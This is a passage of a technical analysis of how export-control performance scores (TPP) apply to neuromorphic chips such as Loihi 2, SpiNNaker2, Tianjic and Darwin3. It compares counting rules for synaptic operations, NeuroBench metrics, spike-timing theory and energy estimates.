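- Count each SynOp as half a MAC, because an addition is one of the two operations in a MAC. The TPP is 80.
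- Count the MACs that a dense chip would need to process the same inputs in the same time. This dense-equivalent rate depends on the network.

For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs at 10% density, the results are:

| Timesteps | SynOps per input | Inputs per second | TPP, SynOp as a MAC | TPP, SynOp as half a MAC | TPP, dense-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 million | 160 | 80 | 1,600 |
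| 4 | 400,000 | 25 million | 160 | 80 | 400 |
| 20 | 2,000,000 | 5 million | 160 | 80 | 80 |

The same chip scores from 80 to 1,600, and the highest value happens to equal the lowest TPP limit in entry 3A090. Using a bit length of 1 with the half-MAC rule would lower the minimum to 10.

The dense-equivalent TPP is the SynOp-as-a-MAC value divided by r × T. The two values are equal at ten timesteps, and the dense-equivalent rule is stricter below that number and more lenient above it. A programmer could raise the dense-equivalent score from 80 to 1,600 without changing the hardware, by finding a network that does the job in one timestep instead of twenty. The score is therefore a poor basis for a licensing decision that officials make before the chip is sold, although of the three rules this one comes closest to measuring what the buyer gains.

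Counting a SynOp as a MAC gives a stable number and is clearly correct for graded spikes. For binary spikes, it overstates the chip's performance in the regulator's favor, because the chip adds without multiplying. Counting each SynOp as half a MAC describes a binary chip's arithmetic better but has little support in the legal wording, under which an operation either is a MAC or does not count.

### How NeuroBench counts

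NeuroBench is a set of benchmark tasks and measuring software that researchers from universities and companies, including Intel, developed so that spiking and conventional networks could compete on the same terms. Instead of converting SynOps into MACs, Yik and colleagues report three separate counts for each run of a network, or "pass":

- dense operations, which include every connection, whether or not its input or weight is zero
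- effective MACs, which leave out zero inputs and zero weights and apply where the inputs are ordinary numbers
- effective accumulates, which leave out the same zeros but apply where the inputs are binary spikes

NeuroBench's source code counts all operations in a layer as accumulates if the layer's input consists of spikes, and as multiply-accumulates (MACs) otherwise. Under this rule, operations on graded spikes count as MACs. So do operations on 8-bit activations with weights of −1, 0 and +1, although suitable hardware would only add and subtract.

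Some of the first results show why the separation is useful:

| Task and network | Dense operations per pass | Effective MACs | Effective accumulates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords, conventional | 25.9 million | 7.85 million | 0 | 97.1% correct |
| Spoken keywords, spiking | 3.39 million | 0 | 365,000 | 93.5% correct |
| Objects in event-camera video, part spiking | 98.5 billion | 37.6 billion | 560 million | 0.271 precision |
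| Finger movement from a monkey's brain signals, conventional | 4,704 | 3,836 | 0 | R² = 0.593 |
| Finger movement from a monkey's brain signals, spiking | 4,900 | 0 | 276 | R² = 0.593 |

On spoken keywords, the spiking network processes the recording in 5-millisecond slices, so one second of sound takes 200 passes. Each pass needs about a twentieth of the operations the conventional network uses to process the whole second at once. Over 200 passes, the total is 73 million accumulates, more than nine times the conventional network's effective MACs and almost three times its dense ones. The spiking network's effective density is 11%, close to the figure in the worked example, and 200 timesteps is far past the break-even point.

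The comparison would change for a device that listens continuously. The spiking network can update its answer every 5 milliseconds. A conventional network that reprocessed the latest second of sound that often would need about 1.6 billion effective MACs per second, over 20 times as many operations as the spiking network performs.

On the finger-movement task, both networks run 250 times per second and predict equally well, so no extra timesteps offset the sparsity, and 276 accumulates replace 3,836 MACs. A conversion rate based on the keyword task would equate one MAC with about nine SynOps, whereas one based on finger movement would equate about 14 MACs with one SynOp. The two rates differ by a factor of roughly 130, even though the keyword figure favours the spiking network by ignoring its lower accuracy. In *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*, a spiking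 network reached the target accuracy on a standard handwritten-digit test with about as many SynOps as a conventional network needed MACs. The paper nevertheless describes the two as "not directly comparable", because it is unclear how many SynOps replace a MAC for any given task.

The network that finds objects in video has spiking layers in place of some conventional ones, but accumulates make up only 1.5% of its effective operations. Yik and colleagues conclude that such a network may not justify special circuits for additions, and a chip that runs it well would need ordinary multipliers, which a MAC-based score counts.

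NeuroBench's operation counts exclude neuron updates, such as the leak and the reset, because their cost depends on how a particular chip implements them. They also exclude data preparation, for example turning sound into spikes, and the software does not yet define the counts for analog chips or for networks that run in continuous time. An operation on a 4-bit weight counts as much as one on a 16-bit weight, and precision is reflected only in a separate measure of memory use.

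Operation counts also leave out data movement. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) reports that other researchers estimated memory traffic from NeuroBench's results by assuming three reads and one write for each MAC, and two reads and one write for each accumulate. By that estimate, replacing a MAC with an accumulate removes the multiplication but only a quarter of the memory accesses. Fixed ratios like these also don't account for savings from scheduling, such as SENECA's processing of spikes in groups of four.

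NeuroBench tests finished chips separately, measuring accuracy, speed and energy use on a whole task, including data preparation. These tests can compare a spiking chip with a GPU without a shared definition of an operation. But each result applies to one chip running one program, so a licensing officer cannot derive from it the theoretical peak that the export formula requires.

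## What would Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic score?

An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP if its maker publishes how many multipliers it has, how fast they run and how many bits they take. The developers of Tianjic and SpiNNaker2 publish all three numbers, which give scores of about 12 and 47. Loihi 2 is harder to score because Intel's ratings describe a whole system, and they give scores from 1 to 139 depending on what counts as an operation. All of these scores are far below 1,600, the lowest limit in entry 3A090. But there is also a separate 8 TOPS threshold, and only the highest Loihi 2 score would put a chip above it.

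### Tianjic

Tianjic is a research chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing that runs both conventional and spiking networks. Pei, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, describe a die of 14.44 mm² in 28-nanometre technology. It has 156 cores with about 22 kilobytes of memory each, and holds roughly 40,000 neurons and 10 million connections. In each clock cycle, a core can perform 16 MACs on 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The clock runs at 300 MHz, so

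- 156 cores × 16 MACs × 300 million cycles per second = 0.749 trillion MACs per second
- TPP = 2 × 0.749 × 8 = 12.0

The published performance is 19% lower. In conventional mode, the chip reaches 1,278 billion operations per second per watt and draws 0.95 W, which gives 1.21 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 9.7. The gap arises because the multipliers are idle for part of each round. A full core has 256 inputs and 256 neurons, so its 16 MAC units need 4,096 cycles to process all 65,536 connections, but a complete round of computation and communication takes 5,050 cycles. BIS uses the theoretical maximum, so the score is 12.0.

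In spiking mode, Tianjic reaches 649 billion SynOps per second per watt. This is about half the figure for conventional mode, almost entirely because a MAC conventionally counts as two operations and a SynOp as one. The review *Spiking Neural Network Integrated Circuits* (2022) lists Tianjic at 608 billion SynOps per second. In conventional mode, the chip performs 1.21 trillion operations per second, or 607 billion MACs, so it handles connections at about the same speed in both modes.

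The rates match because both modes use the same MAC units. When the input is a binary spike from a single timestep, the core can save energy by skipping the multiplication and only adding the weight, but the addition still takes one slot in a MAC unit. The published spiking rate corresponds to processing all 10 million connections in every round, so it is a peak rate, like a GPU's. A network with few spikes would perform far fewer SynOps.

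How a regulator counts SynOps hardly matters for a chip like this, because the exporter has to use the mode with the highest score, and that is conventional mode in every case. Spiking mode has a TPP of 9.7 if each SynOp counts as a MAC, 4.9 if it counts as half a MAC, and zero if additions are left out.

A designer could avoid that result by leaving out the multipliers, but Pei and colleagues found that supporting both modes added only about 3% to the area of the cores and made a spiking network more accurate at recognizing images of handwritten digits. Some neurons in this network had more inputs than one core could take. When the cores exchanged only binary spikes, the network got 85.0% of the images right. Letting some cores pass on partial sums as ordinary numbers raised this to 96.5%, and power rose only from 0.397 to 0.406 W.

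Pei and colleagues also report 1.6 to about 100 times the throughput of an NVIDIA Titan Xp GPU, but this does not show that a single Tianjic chip is faster than the GPU or that a TPP of 12 greatly understates the chip. The GPU processed one input at a time, which left most of its arithmetic units idle. For networks too large for the available hardware, the team simulated as many Tianjic cores as the network needed and ignored the overhead of communication between chips.

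### SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker2 comes from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes 152 cores on a 102 mm² die, which GlobalFoundries manufactures in its 22-nanometre 22FDX process. Each core contains an Arm Cortex-M4F, a small general-purpose processor common in microcontrollers, along with 128 kilobytes of memory and an array of 64 MAC units. The whole chip has 19.8 megabytes of memory and can use up to 8 gigabytes of external DRAM.

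The MAC arrays are easy to score. They take 8-bit inputs and run at up to 300 MHz, so

- 152 cores × 64 MACs × 300 million cycles per second = 2.918 trillion MACs per second
- TPP = 2 × 2.918 × 8 = 46.7

This agrees with the theoretical maximum of 5.837 TOPS that Scholze and colleagues give. They measured at most 4.563 TOPS, on matrix multiplications from a language model. The arrays also accept 16-bit inputs by joining neighbouring units in pairs, which halves the rate and doubles the bit length, so the TPP stays the same.

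The 152 Arm Cortex-M4 cores can each do one 32-bit MAC per cycle, so together they add only 2 × 0.0456 × 32 = 2.9, bringing the total to just under 50.

The MAC arrays reach 5.8 TOPS, not far below the 8 TOPS threshold. *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (Höppner, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype with a top speed of 400 MHz. A full chip at that speed would reach 7.8 TOPS.

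The score is a poor guide to SpiNNaker2's performance on spiking networks, because the chip normally simulates them in software on its Arm cores. A timer wakes the cores at every timestep, typically once per millisecond, to process the spikes that have arrived and update their neurons. With 1,024 neurons, a core can process up to 12 million synaptic events per second, or about one every 25 clock cycles. The whole chip can process 1.8 billion per second.

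Counting each event as an 8-bit MAC gives a TPP of 2 × 0.0018 × 8 = 0.03. The MAC arrays score 1,600 times as much. Without them, the chip's TPP would drop from about 50 to 3, but it could still simulate the same spiking networks on its Arm cores. In one test, Scholze and colleagues ran a network of 7,859 spiking neurons that recognized hand gestures from an event camera in real time with 92% accuracy.

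Programmers can also use the MAC arrays for spiking networks. *Fast Switching Serial and Parallel Paradigms of SNN Inference* (2024) presents a way to choose between serial processing on the Arm core and parallel processing on the array. However, Höppner and colleagues point out that one-bit spikes leave the multipliers partly unused and that only graded inputs use them fully.

Even on conventional networks, the TPP is only a rough guide to the chip's speed. Scholze and colleagues ran six network layers on NVIDIA's A100 GPU and on SpiNNaker2 at half its top clock speed. The A100's peak 8-bit rate is about 210 times SpiNNaker2's at that clock speed. On a small fully connected layer, the GPU was only nine times as fast and used 21 times as much energy. On a large matrix multiplication, it was 720 times as fast and used a quarter of the energy.

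SpiNNaker2 performed so poorly on the large multiplication mainly because it spent most of its time moving data to and from DRAM. Its two DRAM interfaces together carry 6.4 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,800 for an H200. A chip with a TPP of 47 might therefore deliver much more or much less than 1/340 of an H200's performance, depending on whether the network fits in the chip's own memory.

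### Loihi 2 and the two ratings of Hala Point

Loihi 2 is Intel's second neuromorphic research chip, made with an early version of the Intel 4 process. It has six small conventional processors and up to 128 neuron cores, each with up to 128 kilobytes of memory for connections and room for up to 8,192 neurons. AnandTech's *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip* reports that the chip has 2.3 billion transistors, about 25 megabytes of memory and an area of 31 mm².

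*Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) puts the number of usable cores at 126 or 128, depending on the revision, while *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) puts it at 120. These differences barely affect the score. An exporter would need to know how many multiplications a core can do at once, which can't be read directly from Intel's ratings.

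The ratings are for Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips that Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In its announcement, Intel (2024) states that the system can perform up to 20 quadrillion operations per second, or 20 petaops, on conventional neural networks. It also states that the system can process over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. Dividing by the number of chips gives two very different scores:

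- 20,000 trillion operations / 1,152 = 17.4 trillion operations per second, and 17.4 × 8 = 139
- 380 trillion SynOps / 1,152 = 0.33 trillion SynOps per second, and 2 × 0.33 × 8 = 5.3

Some outlets give a higher figure for conventional networks, such as the 30 petaops in SiliconANGLE's *Intel unveils brain-inspired neuromorphic chip system for more energy-efficient AI workloads* (2024), which would raise the score from 139 to 208. Intel's announcement gives 20, both in words and as "20 petaops", so the score of 139 uses that figure.

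The two scores for the same chips differ by a factor of 26. If each SynOp counts as two operations, 380 trillion SynOps make only 0.76 petaops. Hala Point therefore cannot carry out 20 petaops of multiplying and adding, and it must skip most of the operations in that figure.

According to a footnote in the announcement, Intel ran the test on a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each and fed it random noise. Intel had removed 90% of the connections, and only 10% of the sigma-delta neurons sent a message at any step, so the chips had to process only about 1% of the original connections.

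Intel attaches the footnote to its efficiency figure of 15 TOPS per watt, not to the 20 petaops. But it gives both figures in one sentence, and three calculations suggest that they come from the same kind of test:

- At 15 TOPS per watt, 20 petaops would take about 1,300 W, half of the system's maximum of 2,600 W.
- If the chips skip 99 of every 100 MACs, 20 petaops means 100 trillion SynOps per second, comfortably within the limit of 380 trillion.
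- The full network would have 62 billion connections and need 62 gigabytes for its 8-bit weights. The memory for connections in all of Hala Point's cores adds up to about 18 gigabytes, so the system could hold the network only after pruning.

The 20 petaops are thus almost certainly a dense-equivalent rate. There are four ways to turn Intel's figures into a score:

| What counts as performed | Hala Point (petaops) | One chip (TOPS) | TPP of one chip | Above 8 TOPS? |
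|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every connection of the full network | 20 | 17.4 | 139 | yes |
| Every connection left after pruning, active or not | 2 | 1.7 | 14 | no |
| The highest SynOp rate that Intel gives | 0.76 | 0.66 | 5.3 | no |
| The SynOps needed in the test | 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.4 | no |

The score of 14 excludes the benefit of pruning but still includes that of skipping silent neurons. It is more than twice what the chip could achieve with every neuron active, so it is not a dense rate.

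A score of about 5 fits the export formula best. Loihi 2's cores support both dense and sparse connections, according to *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2*, so BIS's note on chips that process both dense and sparse matrices, which requires the dense value, seems to apply. On a dense matrix with every input active, the chip cannot do more than its maximum number of SynOps.

The first Loihi provides a rough check on these rates. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) gives its peak as 37.5 billion SynOps per second. Intel reports that Loihi 2 performs synaptic operations up to five times as fast, which would be 0.19 trillion per second. That is about half the rate from Hala Point, but only 1/46 of the rate behind the score of 139.

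The score could be somewhat higher than 5 for two reasons. First, Loihi 2 can send 32-bit messages, and if it processed them as fast as 8-bit ones, the score would be 21. Second, neuron updates can also include multiplications. Intel gives 240 trillion neuron operations per second for Hala Point, or 0.21 trillion per chip. If each neuron operation contained one 32-bit MAC, the score would rise by another 13. Even with a total score of 34, the chip would perform only about 1.1 trillion operations per second, including neuron updates.

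Entry 3A991.p has no note about dense matrices, so whether an exporter would list Loihi 2 there depends on which performance figure they use. The chip exceeds the 8 TOPS threshold under Intel's headline figure, which counts skipped operations, but not under the SynOp rate.

### Hala Point and a single H200

The same ambiguity affects any comparison between Hala Point and a GPU. Hala Point has a total TPP of 160,000 by the dense-equivalent count, about as much as ten H200s, but 6,080 by the SynOp count, or 38% of one H200.

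| | Hala Point | One H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | 1,152 | 1 |
| 8-bit rate, skipped operations included | 20,000 TOPS | 1,979 TOPS (dense) |
| 8-bit rate, skipped operations excluded | 760 TOPS | 1,979 TOPS |
| Total TPP | 160,000 or 6,080 | 15,832 |
| Memory | about 29 gigabytes, on the chips | 141 gigabytes of DRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 16,000 terabytes per second | 4.8 terabytes per second |
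| Maximum power | 2,600 W | 700 W |

Hala Point would match ten H200s only on a network that still worked after losing 90% of its connections, and in which 90% of the neurons stayed silent at each step. Intel's test used random noise, which has no right answers, so it could not measure accuracy and does not show that any useful network meets these conditions. If a network needed all its connections and all its neurons were active, Hala Point would be slower than one H200 and use almost four times the power.

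Hala Point's clearest advantage is memory bandwidth, which is more than 3,000 times that of the H200. Each Loihi 2 chip has about 14 terabytes per second, nearly three times as much as an H200. This bandwidth also lets Hala Point work efficiently on one input at a time, which a GPU cannot do. None of it would count toward the DRAM bandwidth limit in the January 2026 rule, because the traffic stays on the chips.

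The system uses a lot of silicon for little storage. Its 1,152 dies have a combined area of about 35,700 mm², over 40 times the largest die that standard lithography machines can print. Intel gives the system's capacity as 128 billion synapses, but its 29 gigabytes of memory provide less than two bits for each. Networks of that size must therefore share weights between connections or store each weight in very few bits.

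### Performance density

All three chips fall below a TPP of 1,600, the level at which performance density starts to matter. It would matter for larger versions of these designs, where the manufacturing process also makes a difference.

SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic both have planar transistors, so presumably only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies to them, and the density limits do not. SpiNNaker2 has a TPP of 0.46 per mm² of actual area, and Tianjic has 0.83. At those densities, a chip would need about 10,500 mm² of SpiNNaker2's design or 5,800 mm² of Tianjic's to reach 4,800. The largest printable die is smaller than 900 mm².

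Intel 4 is a non-planar process, so Loihi 2 has a density. Sources disagree about the chip's area. Scholze and colleagues list 60 mm², but that is the area of the first Loihi, and Intel describes the new cores as about half the size of the old ones, so 31 mm² is more plausible. That area gives a density of 0.17 with the SynOp score and 4.5 with the dense-equivalent score.

If Intel built a larger chip from the same cores, a die of about 360 mm² would reach a TPP of 1,600 at a density of 4.5 under the dense-equivalent score. Paragraph b of the entry would cover that chip if Intel sold it for data centres. Under the SynOp score, even the largest printable die would have a TPP of only about 150. Whether an exporter needed a licence for the 360 mm² chip would therefore depend on the counting method.

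### Larger and newer systems

The largest Chinese neuromorphic system is built from Darwin3, a spiking chip from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes 575 neuron cores with up to 4,096 neurons each, for a total of up to 2.35 million. The die is made in a planar 22-nanometre process and measures 358.5 mm², more than 11 times the area of Loihi 2. Weights can have up to 16 bits.

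Ma and colleagues give the energy per SynOp but not a maximum rate, which can be estimated from power consumption. According to *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025), the Darwin Monkey system connects 960 of the chips and runs on about 2,000 W, or 2.1 W per chip. At 5.47 picojoules per SynOp, each chip could perform 0.38 trillion SynOps per second if all the power went into SynOps. The TPP would then be about 6 with 8-bit weights or 12 with 16-bit weights.

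A chip could exceed this figure by running faster on more power, but the figure is far below the limit. At 400 MHz, each core would have to complete about 650 16-bit MACs per cycle for the chip to reach a TPP of 4,800. In the design Ma and colleagues describe, a multiplication takes two cycles and an addition takes one.

By the same estimate, all of Darwin Monkey could perform about 370 trillion SynOps per second, almost the same as Hala Point. It has over 2 billion neurons to Hala Point's 1.15 billion, but the number of neurons does not affect TPP. With 8-bit weights, its TPP would be about 5,900, again less than half that of one H200.

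SpiNNaker2 chips also form a much larger machine in Dresden, which has about 35,000 of them and more than 5 million cores. The chips' MAC arrays have a combined TPP of about 1.6 million, about the same as 100 H200s. Scholze and colleagues report that the software for running large workloads across the machine is still in development.

IBM's NorthPole shows how much higher a brain-inspired chip can score when it doesn't use spikes. Like neuromorphic chips, it keeps its memory beside its arithmetic units, but it runs conventional neural networks. Scholze and colleagues list it at 200 TOPS with 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,600, exactly the lowest limit in 3A090. It falls outside the entry because its area of about 800 mm² gives it a performance density of only about 2.

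*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. His benchmark is the brain's power consumption of about 20 W, but no such chip exists to score yet.

The table compares the chips under each counting method. For the planar chips, the last column divides TPP by the whole die area, although BIS would not count that area.

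| Chip and basis of the score | TOPS | TPP | Share of an H200's TPP | TPP per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, skipped operations included | 17.4 | 139 | 1/114 | 4.5 |
| Loihi 2, SynOps as 8-bit MACs | 0.66 | 5.3 | 1/3,000 | 0.17 |
| SpiNNaker2, MAC arrays | 5.8 | 46.7 | 1/340 | 0.46 (planar) |
| SpiNNaker2, synaptic events on the Arm cores | 0.004 | 0.03 | 1/540,000 | 0.0003 (planar) |
| Tianjic, conventional mode | 1.5 | 12.0 | 1/1,300 | 0.83 (planar) |
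| Tianjic, spiking mode | 1.2 | 9.7 | 1/1,600 | 0.67 (planar) |
| Darwin3, estimate from power, 8-bit weights | 0.76 | 6 | 1/2,600 | 0.02 (planar) |
| NorthPole, 8-bit mode | 200 | 1,600 | 1/10 | 2 |

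## How much can the timing of a spike carry?

Spike timing probably doesn't let a spiking chip do much more useful work per operation than a GPU, so it gives little reason to think the low scores of Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic are misleading. A spike can carry information in its arrival time, which a count of synaptic operations ignores. But a single well-timed spike carries about as much information as one ordinary number, and a network that uses such spikes performs roughly one operation wherever a conventional network performs one MAC.

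### Four ways to send an 8-bit value

An 8-bit value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Rate coding takes up to 255 spikes to send it, while a graded spike carries it in one packet. With time-to-first-spike coding, the neuron fires once, and fires earlier for larger values. A neuron can also send the eight bits in sequence, firing for each 1 and staying silent for each 0.

The table applies these codes to a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, assuming the input values are spread evenly between 0 and 255.

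| Code | Timesteps | Spikes per value | Operations in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 255 | up to 255, on average 127.5 | 127.5 million additions |
| Time to first spike | 256 | 1 | 1 million, each scaled by the spike's timing |
| Graded spike | 1 | 1 | 1 million MACs |
| Binary digits | 8 | up to 8, on average 4 | 4 million additions of shifted weights |

Time-to-first-spike coding needs far fewer operations than rate coding, but as many as graded spikes or a conventional chip, which needs 1 million MACs. It also takes longer, because each extra bit of precision doubles the number of time slots. A 16-bit value would need 65,536. If every layer waits for the one before it, an 8-bit input takes 4,096 timesteps to pass through 16 layers, although different layers can work on successive inputs at the same time.

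### What Maass proved

Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, proved that a neuron that responds to timing can still do two tasks that a conventional unit cannot.

In the first task, coincidence detection, the network receives n pairs of bits and must report whether both bits are 1 in any pair. A single spiking neuron can do this if the two connections of each pair have the same delay and different pairs have very different delays. Two spikes from one pair then arrive together and push the neuron's potential over the threshold, while all other spikes arrive separately. A network of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, needs at least n / log₂(n + 1) units, or 101 for 1,000 pairs.

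The second task is to report whether any two of n numbers are equal, when unequal numbers always differ by at least 1. If each number sets the time of one spike, equal numbers produce simultaneous spikes, and again one spiking neuron is enough. Maass proved that a network of sigmoidal units, whose output varies smoothly, needs at least (n − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units. A biological neuron probably needs more than two simultaneous spikes to fire, so Maass also analysed a version that requires six. With 10,000 connections, roughly the number a biological neuron has, the sigmoidal network still needs at least 1,663 hidden units.

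These theorems concern the number of neurons, not the number of operations. For 10,000 numbers, the spiking neuron performs 10,000 synaptic operations. A sigmoidal network would need at least 4,997 hidden units, and if each were connected to every input, the network would perform about 50 million MACs. A programmer using a conventional computer would instead sort the numbers, which puts equal numbers next to each other. Sorting takes roughly 130,000 comparisons, which do not count toward TPP either.

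For most practical functions, Maass argues only that if a conventional network of s units approximates the function well, a spiking network can do so with a fixed multiple of s neurons. Maass's *Fast sigmoidal networks via spiking neurons* (1997) shows that networks of noisy spiking neurons can approximate any continuous function. Even these results depend on the shape of the pulse that a spike produces in the receiving neuron's potential. If the pulse is rectangular, no number of spiking neurons can check whether x₁ + x₂ = x₃ for arbitrary real numbers, which three threshold units can do. Pulses that rise and fall gradually remove this limit because they let an incoming spike slightly shift the neuron's firing time.

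This work does not cover training or networks with billions of weights. A large language model might contain many tests for coincidence or hardly any, and we cannot tell which from the theorems. A more recent result gives conventional networks the advantage on one measure of capacity. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) measures a network's capacity by the number of regions it can divide its possible inputs into. For a conventional network with L layers of w neurons, the upper bound is 2^(L×w), so depth adds capacity. For a spiking network that runs in T timesteps, the bound is 2^(T×w) however many layers it has, because only the first layer divides the continuous input and later layers can merge regions but not split them. By this measure, a spiking network needs 100 timesteps to match the bound for a conventional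 network of the same width with 100 layers.

### From a rectified unit to a single spike

The best evidence that single spikes can replace ordinary numbers is an exact translation between the two. Many conventional networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum, add a constant called the bias, and output the result, or zero if it is negative. Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2024), in *High-performance deep spiking neural networks with 0.3 spikes per neuron*, turn each ReLU into a neuron that fires at most once.

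Take a unit with inputs 0.8 and 0.5, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of −0.1. Its output is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2. The spiking version works as follows, if each layer has a time window of length 1:

1. **Encoding.** An input x produces a spike at time 1 − x, so the spikes arrive at 0.2 and 0.5. An input of zero produces no spike.
2. **Adding up.** Each arriving spike changes the rate at which the neuron's potential rises, rather than the potential itself. The first weight acts for 0.8 time units and the second for 0.5, so at time 1 the potential is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3.
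3. **Firing.** From time 1, the potential rises at a fixed rate of 1 per time unit. The threshold is 1.1, which is the window's length minus the bias. The potential reaches it after another 0.8 time units, and the neuron fires at 1.8.
4. **Decoding.** The value of the spike is the time left until the window closes at 2, which is 0.2.

A neuron that has not reached its threshold by time 2 does not fire, just as a ReLU outputs zero for a negative sum. Neurons in the last layer never fire, and the network's answer is read directly from their potentials.

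The fixed rate in the third step makes deep networks of this kind trainable. In an earlier version of the mapping, the rate depended on each neuron's weights, and small corrections could grow out of control as they passed back through the layers. With a fixed rate of 1, the spiking and conventional networks have identical weights and follow the same path during training. On a test with handwritten digits, the new version fitted all the training examples in under 100 passes through the data, while the old one took around 2,000.

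Stanojevic and colleagues converted conventional networks with VGG16, a standard image-classifier design, into spiking networks and trained both versions a little further. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and PLACES365 contains larger pictures of 365 kinds of scene. In the rows marked "sparse", the training also penalized activity.

| Task | Conventional accuracy | Spiking accuracy | Spikes per neuron |
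|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.69% | 93.69% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse | 93.28% | 93.27% | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.23% | 72.24% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, sparse | 72.20% | 72.21% | 0.24 |
| PLACES365 | 53.86% | 53.86% | 0.54 |
| PLACES365, sparse | 48.88% | 48.85% | 0.27 |

The spiking network is as accurate as the conventional one. Sparsity reduces accuracy only slightly on the two easier tasks, but by five percentage points on PLACES365. However, the spike counts do not show that timing saves operations. A spiking neuron fires exactly when the corresponding ReLU is not zero, so at 0.20 spikes per neuron, 80% of the conventional network's activations are also zero. A chip with graded spikes could skip those zeros and perform the same number of operations.

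These results come from GPU simulations, with spike times far more precise than a chip with a few timesteps could provide. When Stanojevic and colleagues limited each layer to 16 timesteps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 90% after further training. Sixteen timesteps correspond to about 4 bits of precision, which conventional networks also tolerate fairly well.

The mapping has covered only some kinds of network. In the preprint, Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2023) list skip connections, which bypass layers, and continuous input such as video as unsolved problems. Large language models use skip connections throughout. They also multiply activations by each other, whereas the mapping handles only sums of inputs multiplied by fixed weights.

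### Where the multiplication reappears

In the example, an input spike only switches a weight on. But the weight then acts until the window closes, so its total effect is the weight times the elapsed time. That is the same product, 0.5 × 0.8, that a conventional chip computes. Hardware can form it in different ways:

- An event-driven digital core can multiply the weight by the remaining time as soon as the spike arrives. This is an ordinary MAC.
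- An analog circuit can let a current proportional to the weight charge a capacitor until the window closes. The charge is the current times the time. Stanojevic and colleagues point out that engineers have developed circuits of this kind independently of research on spiking networks.
- A digital core that runs in timesteps can store both a potential and a rate of change for each neuron. It adds the weight to the rate when a spike arrives, and adds the rate to the potential at every timestep.

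The last method needs no multipliers and few additions. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 8-bit values require at most 1 million weight additions. Updating 1,000 potentials over 256 timesteps takes another 256,000, and the firing phase takes about 256,000 more. In total, roughly 1.5 million additions replace 1 million 8-bit MACs, whereas a rate code would need 127.5 million additions. The method is much less efficient when neurons have few inputs. With ten inputs per neuron, timestep updates would outnumber weight additions by about 50 to one.

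Whether BIS counts additions as MACs matters more for such a chip. If it did, the chip's score would reflect its useful work on dense networks about as well as a GPU's score does, whereas the score of a chip that uses rate coding would not. An official could argue that adding a rate to a potential 200 times is multiplication by 200, but the rule does not address the question.

### Fewer operations or cheaper ones?

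Energy use does not affect a chip's TPP, but it affects whether anyone would want to build a large system from spiking chips. A spiking network can save energy by performing fewer operations or by using less energy per operation, and published estimates often combine the two savings.

*Attacking the Spike* (2022) uses the older method to estimate energy. It assigns 4.6 picojoules to a 32-bit MAC and 0.9 to an addition, a ratio of 5.1. One spiking network for CIFAR-10 performs 0.41 times as many operations as its conventional counterpart, so the estimated energy saving is 5.1 / 0.41, or a factor of 12.6. The reduction in operations accounts for a factor of only 2.5. A spiking VGG16 network for a larger image dataset performs 2.9 times as many operations as the conventional version, but its estimated energy use is still 1.8 times lower, entirely because each operation is assumed to use less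 energy.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025) trace the factor of 5.1 to measurements published in 2014 and list several papers on motion detection that rely on it. The factor covers only arithmetic. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use a model in which an addition uses one unit of energy, a multiplication four and a memory access five. With memory included, a MAC with four memory accesses uses 25 units and an addition with three uses 16, only 36% less energy.

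Newer spiking models also show sparse activity. In *LongSpike* (2026), a model for long sequences, an average of 6.46% of neurons fire at each step. However, the paper estimates energy from operation counts and leaves out hardware details.

### Break-even points with memory traffic

If only operations are counted, a spiking network breaks even with a conventional one at one spike per connection for each input. In *Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?*, Dampfhoffer and colleagues (2022) also accounted for memory accesses and for conventional chips' ability to reuse data and skip zeros. They found a break-even point between 0.15 and 1.38 spikes per connection, depending on how efficient the conventional chip is.

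A fair comparison also has to match precision. *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?* argues that the timesteps of a spiking network are analogous to the bits of a conventional activation, and proposes a "Bit Budget" to replace synaptic operations in energy estimates. In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) similarly pair each rate-coded network that runs for T timesteps with a conventional one whose activations have just enough bits to represent T + 1 values. For example, a network with seven timesteps is paired with one that uses 3-bit activations rather than 32-bit ones.

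For arithmetic alone, their condition for the spiking network to use less energy is approximately

T × s < k × d

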